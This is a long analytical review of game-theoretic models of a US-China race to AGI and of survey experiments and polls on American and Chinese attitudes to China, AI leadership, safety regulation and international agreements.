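In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, try to identify when each game applies. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The winner gets *A* and the other country gets a smaller benefit, *B*. Each chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Haste by either country reduces both countries'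 payoffs by *c*, which covers accidents, misuse, war and loss of control.

A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game. Abraham and colleagues stop at this distinction, but putting their payoffs into the trust formula gives a simple result:

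*p\** = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so that speeding up alone is worth 12. If *c* is 10, no amount of trust is enough for restraint. If *c* is 15, a country needs trust of 0.8, and if *c* is 24, it needs 0.5. Restraint is also easier if the gap between *A* and *B* is smaller, as it would be if Fearon is right to doubt how decisive a lead in AI would be.

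Concern for relative gains makes restraint harder. If each country subtracts *k* times its rival's payoff from its own, as in the earlier example of the chip deal, the trust it needs rises by a factor of (1 + *k*)/(1 − *k*). With *c* at 24 and *k* at one third, the required trust doubles from 0.5 to 1. It rises because the country cares more about coming first and minds a shared disaster less, since its rival suffers too. In a zero-sum competition, where *k* is 1, a disaster that hurt both countries equally would not count as a loss.

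*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country cares about its rival's capability. It predicts that both will cut safety to the minimum. That prediction is largely guaranteed because the payoff includes only the two countries' capabilities and leaves out disaster. The paper justifies this choice by treating defeat as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a future one. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) allows for sabotage and finds that the two countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

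In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They accept the assumptions of those who support a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put survival first. They try to show that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

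On these assumptions, a rival would have good reason to launch a preventive attack. A country could avoid this only if it could hide an enormous project, or if its rival did not understand the stakes or thought it could win the race itself. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over everyone else in their country, which could make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments are in an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

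Katzke and Futerman add that verification could work even if it is far from perfect, because a government will tolerate more doubt when joint restraint is much better than a joint race. Their illustrative payoffs, in the order that fits their argument, are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a government needs trust of only 1/9, or about 0.11, to hold back.

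Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples implies a very different threshold for trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would go ahead. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10 percent, which means its trust that China won't build one would have to be above 0.90. If the risks of war and upheaval at home raised the danger of going ahead to 50 percent, the threshold would fall to 0.50.

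The low figure of 0.11 depends on the assumption that holding back alone is only slightly worse than a joint race. A government that puts survival first would fear being at its rival's mercy. If *S* were −100 instead of 0, that government would need trust of 0.93. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that the dangers of a race grow with its attractions, so joint restraint may be the best outcome for both countries. They give much less support for the claim that a frightened government would need little trust to choose it.

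Their point about concentrated power also raises a problem for the idea that a country makes decisions as a single actor. Citizens and legislators would have good reason to fear a president who controlled a superintelligence, but the president might not see that power as a drawback.

### Agreements that have to survive elections

Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can keep an agreement to hold back if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a country's yearly payoff is *T* = 5 if it races while the other holds back, *R* = 3 if both hold back, and *P* = 1 if both race. Suppose also that each country holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races for good. Let δ, which measures patience, be the value of a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good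 as cheating when δ is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), which is 0.5.

Elections effectively reduce a government's patience, because it has less reason to protect an agreement that the next government may abandon. Suppose yearly patience is 0.9 and each American presidential election, held every four years, has an even chance of ending the agreement. Spread evenly over the four years, that risk leaves the agreement a 0.84 chance of surviving each year. The table shows the effective patience, which must be at least 0.5.

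| | No risk from elections | Even chance of ending at each election |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheating found within a year | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Cheating found after four years | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The agreement survives slow detection or the elections alone, but not both together. With these elections, inspectors would have to find cheating within about two and a half years for the agreement to hold. If detection takes four years, the agreement needs at least a 76 percent chance of surviving each election. Beijing holds no such elections but has to make the same calculation, because the agreement ends for both countries if Washington leaves.

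AGI differs from ordinary repeated dealings because its arrival may end the game. Abraham and colleagues model this by giving each round a chance *q* that nobody develops AGI. Suppose a country that cheats is caught after one round, both countries then race, and neither pace earns more than the other before AGI arrives. By their formula, the agreement holds if *c* is greater than (1 − *q*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). In the earlier example, speeding up alone was worth 12 and the shared cost *c* was 10, which made a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, cheating for one round is worth only 1.2, well below 10, so the agreement holds. It fails once the chance of arrival in a round exceeds 83 percent. An agreement made early might therefore collapse once AGI seems close.

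Cooperation is easier to sustain if countries gain more from joint restraint than from joint racing while the competition is under way. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether they do, and a company that makes money by releasing better models quickly might expect to gain more when everyone races.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) evaluates possible AI agreements by how much a country would improve its chance of winning by being the first to break one. An agreement that relies only on verification may do badly on this test because both countries could find it easy to resume racing suddenly.

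### Safety, hostility and the number of racers

Racing is often a matter of degree, because a developer can be more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams that each choose a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability varies at random between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. A team's own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is close to the argument that a country must race to survive.

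If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, where *s* is the level of safety and *e* is enmity. But with *n* teams, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, in which case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

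The teams behave differently if they know more. With μ set at 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Halving enmity makes the race safer in every row, so politicians who increase hostility towards a rival may also increase the chance of an accident. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If μ is 6 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

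Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knows nothing has to set its level of caution for the average case. This complicates the argument for verification. Inspectors who report only whether a country is keeping to a limit should help, but if they also reveal that the two countries are almost level, they may encourage haste. However, the model does not include agreements or allow a team to stay out of the race.

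### What the models cannot show

All these results depend on payoffs that the modellers chose. Nobody has measured what Washington or Beijing would give up to avoid coming second, and the required trust in Katzke and Futerman's example goes from 0.11 to 0.93 when one number changes. Watching the two countries race would not show which game they are in, because they would race in a prisoner's dilemma and also in an assurance game if they distrusted each other enough. To tell the two games apart, researchers would need to know what each government would do if it were confident that the other was holding back.

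Washington and Beijing may disagree about the risks of racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that they agree, and list this among the limitations of their model. Suppose speeding up alone is worth 12, and Washington puts the shared harm from racing at 24 while Beijing puts it at 10. Washington would hold back if it trusted Beijing to do the same, but that trust would be misplaced, because Beijing would race whatever it expected Washington to do. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, review models in which misperceptions that stay private lead to conflict traps, while public ones eventually give way to cooperation.

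Most of the models also treat each state as a single actor. In RAND's model, governments direct the pace of AI development and companies make no decisions. This leaves out the domestic half of Putnam's two-level game. A modeler can include it crudely by subtracting a domestic penalty from a government's payoff for restraint. That shows what would happen if voters or legislators punished restraint, but researchers would need separate evidence on whether they would, how severely, and whether a leader could persuade them not to.

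## Experiments on foreign threats, party loyalty and fear

Whether voters would punish a leader for restraint depends partly on how they react to warnings about a rival. Most of the relevant survey experiments so far are about China or foreign policy in general, and only one described here is about AI.

### Does a foreign threat unite a divided country?

Some American commentators hope that a rising China might bring Democrats and Republicans together again, since the parties cooperated more on foreign policy while they faced the Soviet Union and drew apart after it collapsed. But much else changed at the same time. Southern states moved to the Republican Party, new rules in Congress rewarded party discipline, and the news media fragmented. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Myrick looks for evidence that doesn't rest on comparing the Cold War with the years after it.

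Myrick began by collecting what members of Congress said about the 30 countries that triggered 71 security crises for the United States between 1873 and 2015. She then trained software to predict each speaker's party from the words alone. If the software is right only half the time, the parties talk about a country in much the same way. Higher accuracy means they differ more. Speeches gave her far more material than votes. Between 2000 and 2015, Congress held 18 recorded votes related to North Korea, while members gave 4,468 speeches that mentioned it.

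Crises had little effect on the partisanship of speeches, changing it by at most a fifth of a standard deviation, and only one version of the analysis could rule out chance. Results were similar for crises that turned violent or involved the Soviet Union. Crises before 1940 do seem to have softened partisan language, but that finding depends on a handful of cases. The study's main weakness is that politicians can use different words while wanting the same policy.

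For the public, Myrick used 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012 to measure how much more the president's own party approved of him than the other party did, a gap that closely follows a standard measure of affective polarisation. The gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during crises. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, half of that effect had gone and chance could explain the rest, although violent crises may have had a longer effect. Polarisation in Congress mattered far more. When it was one standard deviation higher, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations wider. But approval is an indirect measure, because people can back a president in a crisis and still dislike his supporters as much as before.

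The experiment took place in June 2019 with 2,500 American adults. A fifth of them read nothing. The others read a summary of a real intelligence assessment, which warned of China's growing military power, its spying and its ability to disrupt American power grids. Half of these readers learned that the warning came from nonpartisan experts, and the other half that it came from the Trump administration. Some versions added that an "ideological battle" with China would threaten democracy and human rights.

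Among people who read no warning, Republicans saw China as more of a threat than Democrats did. A warning from experts cut this gap to about a third of its size. A warning from Trump doubled it, because Republicans became more worried while Democrats' views did not change. Trump's warning also roughly doubled the gap between the parties on whether using military force against China would be acceptable, widening it by about nine percentage points. The experts' warning did not bring the parties closer on what to do about China.

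None of the warnings made Democrats and Republicans like each other noticeably more. Respondents rated both parties from 0 to 100, and the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other fell by one to three points, which could be chance. The passage about democracy and human rights did not help, although a threat to shared values should be the most likely to remind Americans of what they have in common. The experiment's main weakness is that Trump was the only politician in it, so Democrats may have been resisting him in particular or any Republican.

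Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 reduced dislike between the parties only temporarily. Within two years, the partisan gap in presidential approval was wider than at any earlier point in Myrick's data.

### The same warning from Biden

Yeung and Xu (2025) repeated the experiment in September 2023 and added a warning from President Biden. Voters tend to think of Democrats as doves, so a Democrat who warns about China may be more believable. In experiments on hawks who make peace, a leader's reputation similarly affects how people judge a policy.

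| | Myrick, 2019 | Yeung and Xu, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 2,500 adults | 3,335 Democrats and Republicans |
| Source of the warning | Experts or Trump | Experts, Trump or Biden |
| Main policies | Military force against China | Military spending, limits on scientific exchange, less trade, aid to strategic industries |
| Policy preferences | Trump's warning drove the parties apart | Both parties became tougher, mostly in parallel |
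| Dislike between parties | No significant fall on one measure | No significant fall on four measures |

The warnings did not significantly change how threatening people thought China was, but they raised support for tough policies. Yeung and Xu estimated how warnings from three sources affected support for four policies among Republicans and Democrats, and all 24 estimates were positive. Republicans who read Biden's warning became more hawkish, and so did Democrats who read Trump's.

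They also made 12 comparisons between the parties. Only one difference was statistically significant, and with that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. On a five-point scale, Biden's warning raised support for restricting scientific exchange by 0.24 points more among Democrats than among Republicans, which brought the parties closer. The result closest to Myrick's finding was on military spending, where Trump's warning raised support by 0.20 points less among Democrats than among Republicans. If the warning affected both parties equally, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time.

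Warnings about China did not reduce affective polarisation in either experiment, but a partisan warning drove policy preferences apart in only one. Yeung and Xu think timing explains the difference. Among people who read no warning, both Democrats and Republicans were more worried about China in 2023 than in 2019, so a warning from the other party matched what they already believed. One strong Democrat wrote that they didn't trust much that came from the Trump administration but found this report credible.

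That explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways. Trump was president in 2019 and out of office in 2023. Using force against China is also far more drastic than cutting trade with it, and Democrats might have rejected force in 2023 too. Both experiments are limited by their use of dry summaries, since real politicians try to frighten people. Schwartz and Tierney (2024) found that a vivid warning could reduce affective polarisation if people also learned that leaders of both parties agreed about the danger.

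If the 2023 results apply to AI, a politician of either party could win support for tougher measures by emphasising the threat from Chinese models, with little risk of a backlash from the other party's voters. That would make it easy for politicians to outbid each other on toughness. But the dislike between parties that makes treaties so hard to ratify would remain. Yeung and Xu did not test a message that played down the threat, which a leader seeking an agreement with Beijing might need to send.

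### Does American polarisation embolden rivals?

Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2018 that America's divisions might be the greatest long-term threat to its security, because adversaries exploit them. In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (2024), Myrick and Wang point out that rivals could react in other ways. Rivals might become more cautious, for fear that American leaders would look for a foreign scapegoat. They might push harder only on the issues they care about most, or take little notice.

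In March 2022 Myrick and Wang surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China. Half read four screens of text and pictures about American polarisation, adapted from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The material covered quarrels between the parties, hostility among ordinary Americans and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when supporters of Trump tried to overturn his election defeat. The other half read nothing. Everyone then rated on a five-point scale how assertive China should be towards the United States.

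The two groups' average answers were almost identical. Most respondents wanted China to be about as assertive as it already was, or somewhat more so, whether or not they had just read about American divisions. The text also made no clear difference on Taiwan or the South China Sea, the two issues that respondents thought mattered much more to China than to the United States. This seems to be because respondents did not expect polarisation to weaken the United States or change its foreign policy.

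People who take online surveys in China are better educated, richer and more urban than the population as a whole. Many had probably already heard about American divisions, which would weaken the effect of reading about them. Myrick and Wang reply that they wanted to remind people of the divisions, not teach them about the subject, and that readers did become more doubtful that the two parties ever agree.

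To study governments, Myrick and Wang looked at how eight American rivals, including China, Russia and Iran, behaved in the 60 days before and after the Capitol attack. They used a database in which software reads news reports and scores each action by one government towards another from −10, for fighting, to +10, for the friendliest acts. They compared the change in how the rivals treated the United States with the change in how the rivals treated other countries. If a rival's average score towards the United States fell by 1 after the attack, while its score towards other countries fell by 0.2, the estimated effect would be −0.8.

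Rivals became more hostile to the United States, but mostly in words, and the effect disappeared within about two weeks. On 7 January the database recorded 13 Chinese actions towards the United States, five of them accusations or criticism. Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, contrasted how Americans described the Capitol riot with how they had described events in Hong Kong. The researchers found no rise in hostility towards Taiwan and other places under American protection.

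These results count against the idea that American polarisation quickly leads to foreign aggression, but they are much less informative about slow effects. A government that saw an opportunity in American dysfunction might spend years preparing to use it, and nothing would show up within 60 days. The data are also thin, since nearly half of the pairs of countries had no recorded events. The attack drew attention to political violence and the state of American democracy as well as to polarisation, so the effect of polarisation alone is hard to isolate.

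For AI agreements, how assertive Beijing is may matter less than whether it trusts the next US president to keep a promise. Myrick and Wang did not test that trust, but they list damage to international commitments among the other harms of polarisation.

### An early test of the race argument

Zhang and Dafoe, in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), tested messages about a U.S.-China AI arms race on members of the American public. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning, with both countries spending billions of dollars on AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. Some people then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a senior official who wanted the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. In the third, Stephen Hawking gave the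 same warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

Respondents then said whether they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

On average, Americans weakly agreed with both. Many people did not seem to see a conflict between them, and people's answers to one were almost unrelated to their answers to the other. The race argument and Hawking's appeal had little effect on either answer. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. That figure could refer to the share of people who agreed or to their average score, so it shows the direction of the effect more reliably than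 its size.

Every respondent, including those who read no article, had already learned that an arms race was under way. The official's quotation may therefore have added little, so this result doesn't show that the race argument fails. It is also unclear why the Musk article succeeded and the Hawking article failed. Both warned of war, but they differed in speaker and wording, and either could have mattered.

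In another part of the survey, respondents rated either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. About 46 percent said American research was above average or the best in the world, and 52 percent said the same of Chinese research. A politician who claimed that China was catching up would therefore have met little resistance even then.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came out more than three years before ChatGPT, when few Americans had direct experience of advanced AI. A better test today would randomly assign people to read either the race argument or a message unrelated to China, then ask them about real policy choices, such as licences for advanced models or limits on chip exports. It could also test separately the claims that China is close behind and that losing would be disastrous, since a leader can make either without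 the other.

### Seeing through the rival's eyes

In parallel survey experiments in the United States and China, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that encouraging people to take the other country's perspective could make them more or less willing to escalate, depending on what they already believed. The experiments tested the common proposal that empathy can resolve the security dilemma. Applied to AI, the argument is that if Americans could see their chip controls as Beijing sees them, they would understand why China responds as it does.

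Looking at an American military exercise from the Chinese side can lead people to different conclusions, depending on what they already think of Beijing. Someone who thinks Beijing is frightened may conclude that restraint would calm things down, while someone who thinks it is aggressive may imagine a government waiting for its chance and conclude that restraint would be dangerous. In terms of the game models, taking China's perspective can lower the second person's estimate of the chance that China will hold back.

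Trying harder to imagine what a rival thinks does not necessarily make people better at it. Researchers can seldom check whether it does, because they rarely know what the rival government intended. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, warns that perspective-taking has risks. She thinks American policymakers need to better understand how people in China reason, so that they don't assume the other side thinks as they do. Such knowledge seems more promising than an instruction to empathise, though it takes much longer to acquire.

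### Wanting the rival to lose

In the earlier example, the chip deal was no longer worthwhile for Washington once it put enough weight, *k*, on China's gain. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, help show how much weight ordinary Americans give to such gains. In December 2013 they described a possible trade policy to 2,350 people. In one version the United States gained jobs and its trading partner lost them, in another both countries gained, and in a third the United States lost jobs while its partner gained.

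Americans cared a great deal about their own country's gains. When one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one, only 22 percent supported the policy. But on average they did not mind if the partner gained too. On a four-point scale, support was 2.78 and 2.74 in the two versions where the United States gained, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result, which looks like a *k* of zero, averages two groups with opposite preferences. About two months earlier, Mutz and Kim had surveyed the same people and measured their social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality. People who scored low liked the policy better when both countries gained, while those who scored high liked it better when the partner lost. About half the sample believed that trade helps one country's workers at the expense of another's, and they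 also preferred the partner to lose.

Politicians might therefore increase opposition to a deal by persuading more people that the contest is zero-sum, though the experiment did not test this, because the researchers measured zero-sum beliefs without trying to change them. People who held such beliefs also tended to be older, richer and better educated, and some other difference could explain their preferences. The experiment described a policy about jobs and an unnamed trading partner. Americans might well mind a military rival's gains more.

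In a later experiment, run during the trade war between the United States and China, Yeung and Quek found that when both countries gain, people want their own to gain more (*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, 2022). This is consistent with Mutz and Kim, who compared a partner that gained with one that lost and did not ask which country should gain more. Together, the two results suggest that many voters would accept an AI agreement that benefited China, but that opponents could attack it by arguing that China had gained more. The earlier chip deal would have been easy to attack this way because it gave China the larger gain.

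### From citizens to officials

Survey experiments on citizens can give some evidence of the pressure on officials. If a warning about China makes voters in both parties want tougher policies, a president who favours restraint will find them harder to persuade. But people give up nothing by answering a survey, and none of these experiments measured whether they would change their vote over China, so we can't say how large the penalty for restraint is. Small differences in that penalty decided the outcome in the game models, and we can't infer such differences from a shift of a fifth of a point on a survey scale.

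It is riskier to assume that officials would respond as citizens do. They know more, and a few paragraphs of text are unlikely to change views of China that they have often held for years. They also decide in groups. Kertzer and his co-authors ran a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve (its willingness to stand firm). Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when they received new information. If cabinets behave the same way, a costly signal that would reassure one person might fail to reassure a group of advisers. Other researchers randomise the signal itself, as Lin and Ralston do with signals from China.

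In Pomeroy's experiment, Americans who thought of their country as rising in power saw more threat than those who thought of it as declining, whereas under Copeland's theory, declining states have more reason for fear. The study's evidence on Russian and American elites, some of it from discussions behind closed doors, shows a related pattern, which makes it more likely that officials share the tendency found in the experiment. But nobody randomised what those officials believed about their country's power, so something else could have caused both their confidence and their fear.

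The effect of public opinion on policy is harder to trace in China, because voters can't remove the government. Myrick and Wang cite research showing that Chinese officials respond to the public under some conditions, and that slower economic growth has made the leadership rely more on nationalism. The government can also use public anger to convince foreigners that it cannot back down. But Chinese elites and citizens want different things on many issues. A survey in China can suggest which AI agreements would be unpopular, but not whether Xi would sign them.

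## Surveys of what citizens and officials think

American leaders who want to beat China in AI may be following their voters, or may want the race more than their voters do. For *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) asked 1,931 members of the American public and 1,270 foreign policy experts the same questions in December 2022. The questions were about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of railways, ports, pipelines and other projects abroad, rather than AI. The experts were academics, think tank researchers and policymakers who had worked at assistant director level or above under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump.

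Everyone rated the initiative's threat to American interests from 0 to 6. The policymakers' average was 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than those of the other groups, which were close to the middle of the scale. Republicans saw more of a threat than Democrats in every group, but the gap was only 0.28 points among citizens, compared with 1.05 among policymakers. Think tank researchers who called themselves security experts rated the threat about half a point higher than their colleagues did, while specialists in East Asia rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than other experts did.

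Lin and Ralston conclude that the supposed American consensus on China is overstated, and that open disagreement would help the marketplace of ideas, which Kaufmann judged inadequate before the Iraq war. The results also suggest that officials weren't simply passing on the public's fears. The survey took place under Joe Biden, so many of these policymakers had presumably left office and had no voters to please. Their concern was probably sincere. It could have come from secret intelligence or from careers spent looking for threats, and the survey can't separate the two. Many citizens probably knew little about the initiative, and people who know little about a subject often choose the middle of a scale, so some of the gap may reflect differences in knowledge rather than fear.

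### Chinese messages that reassured and provoked

Lin and Ralston also tested whether China could make Americans feel safer. All respondents read that Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, had called concerns about the initiative's activities in Africa overstated. Some read nothing more, while the others also read one of three reasons, chosen at random.

| Wang's reason | Whose rating of the threat changed | Change on the 0–6 scale |
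|---|---|---:|
| China is waiving and restructuring African debts | Think tank researchers | −0.50 |
| Africa benefits, and the United States could too | Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts | about −0.5 |
| The United States also invests in Africa, so criticism is a double standard | Policymakers and citizens | about +0.23 |

Of these messages, debt relief comes closest to a costly signal, because China gives up money. It reassured think tank researchers, but none of the messages seemed to reassure policymakers as a whole. The appeal to fairness backfired. Lin and Ralston suggest that Americans who don't regard China as an equal may take a request for equal treatment as a demand for more than China is due. If they are right, Beijing would be unwise to argue that it deserves the same chips as everyone else.

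The effect of the appeal to mutual gain is harder to explain with the signalling models. A hostile government could make this appeal as easily as a benign one, yet it had an effect on security experts, who were otherwise among the most suspicious. The tone may have had a real effect, or the result may be due to chance. With four versions of the text, only about 60 policymakers and 60 think tank researchers would have read each one, and comparing so many subgroups will produce some differences by chance. The backlash against the fairness argument among citizens is less likely to be due to chance, since nearly 500 of them would have read each version.

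### How much Americans want to lead in AI

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on the center's June survey of 3,488 adults. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important.

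RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) sounds far more emphatic. RAND paid for the survey of 2,000 people, conducted in spring 2025, from its own income and donations. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher. RAND interpreted this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that the United States must win the race.

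The two surveys' answers are much closer than their headlines. In Pew's survey, 77 percent thought leadership at least somewhat important, roughly comparable to RAND's 72 percent. Just under 45 percent of RAND's respondents chose 9 or 10, and 43 percent of Pew's chose the top of its scale. So a little over two in five Americans seem to care a lot about leading, and about a third seem to care mildly. Neither survey asked what people would give up to lead.

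Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, three times as many as thought the United States was. Even so, most of the public did not regard leadership in AI as very important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to regard it that way, by 54 percent to 34. Trump often talks about dominating AI, which may have influenced his supporters, or he may talk this way because they already like it.

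Much of the worry about Chinese AI seems to reflect a general worry about China. In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more concerned about the prospect of Chinese leadership. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), three-quarters of respondents said they were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States. But between 71 and 82 percent were also concerned about each of the ten other Chinese activities and ambitions in the survey, which included spying, buying American land and overtaking the American economy.

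### Safety against beating China

Several polls in 2026 asked Americans to choose between safety and the AI race, or were presented as doing so. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters. The institute wrote and ran the poll itself, and its report presents the results as a case for binding oversight. The table takes this poll's questions from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives their full wording. Napolitan News Service (2026), a polling and news outlet, paid for its own survey of 1,000 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), written for the polling firm Change Research, reports the firm's survey of 2,702 registered voters and names no outside client.

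| Poll | Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, March | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation of AI companies, or strict regulations that might allow countries like China to lead? | Limited regulation 43%, strict regulations 33% |
| Swartz, April | Should there be stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Should the government review advanced models for serious risks, or avoid new reviews and help American companies develop AI quickly? | Review 69%, speed 19% |
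| AI Policy Institute, June | Is it more important to keep powerful AI from America's enemies and maintain a strategic advantage, or to give developers freedom to innovate? | Strategic advantage 71%, freedom 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Should the United States work with other countries on shared safety standards? Opponents say China would continue without restrictions. | Support 55%, oppose 26% |
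| Reagan Institute, May–June | Should the United States ease limits on selling technology with possible military uses, in return for rare earth minerals and farm purchases? | Support 48%, oppose 44% |

Safety came out ahead whenever a question set it against speed or the risk of a Chinese lead, but its margin varied from 10 to 50 points. Wording probably explains much of this variation. Napolitan's question includes a possible Chinese victory in one of its two answers. The AI Policy Institute's question mentions foreign competitors only in its introduction, and its speed answer promises quick development by American companies. Its safety answer lists cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure. People could choose that answer without accepting that China might win. The polls also differed in their samples and dates, so measuring the effect of wording would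 require an experiment that gave each version to a random half of one sample.

The same likely voters who preferred safety reviews to speed also preferred strategic advantage to developers' freedom. These answers are compatible because in both cases people rejected the option that left companies alone. In the same poll, 64 percent supported export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16 percent opposed them. Support was 72 percent among Republicans and 61 percent among Democrats. Swartz reports similar results from a March 2025 Change Research survey, in which majorities wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress but also wanted stricter rules at home.

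A race argument therefore seems to persuade American voters much more as a reason to deny technology to China than as a reason to leave American companies unregulated. Most voters say they support restricting chip sales, but opposing safety rules because of China goes against what most say they want. Even among Republicans, 48 percent told Napolitan News Service that limited regulation was the bigger risk.

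Support for restricting sales may be less firm than it looks. Later in June, the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reported that voters preferred restricting advanced chip sales to maximising exports by 64 percent to 25. But the restriction applied only "when national security requires it", a condition that makes it hard to oppose. When the Reagan Institute asked about easing the limits in a deal that gave the United States something in return, slightly more people supported the idea than opposed it. Voters who dislike selling sensitive technology to China in general might accept it as part of a deal.

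*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes a poll that is weaker evidence on this point. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations with a direct interest in copyright, commissioned the poll. More respondents supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than said it was important for America to lead China in technology. However, a person can agree with all of these, so comparing the levels of support does not show which one people would give up.

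The AI Policy Institute's question about shared standards is the closest of these to one about international restraint. But the argument it presents for the standards refers to coordination with allies, and China appears only as a country that would ignore the rules. The result is therefore of limited use in judging how Americans would react to an agreement that China had signed and inspectors could check. Zhang and Dafoe asked about cooperating with China on AI in an older survey, but only in general terms.

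### Seven countries, including China

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. This avoids relying on one carefully phrased question. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary regulations for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each regulation aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

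People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This understates the preference somewhat, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim. Allowing for those pairs, people chose safety about 60 percent of the time when it competed directly with innovation. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. The proposals didn't include the argument that a rival might benefit from caution, so the experiment can't show how well the preference would hold up against it.

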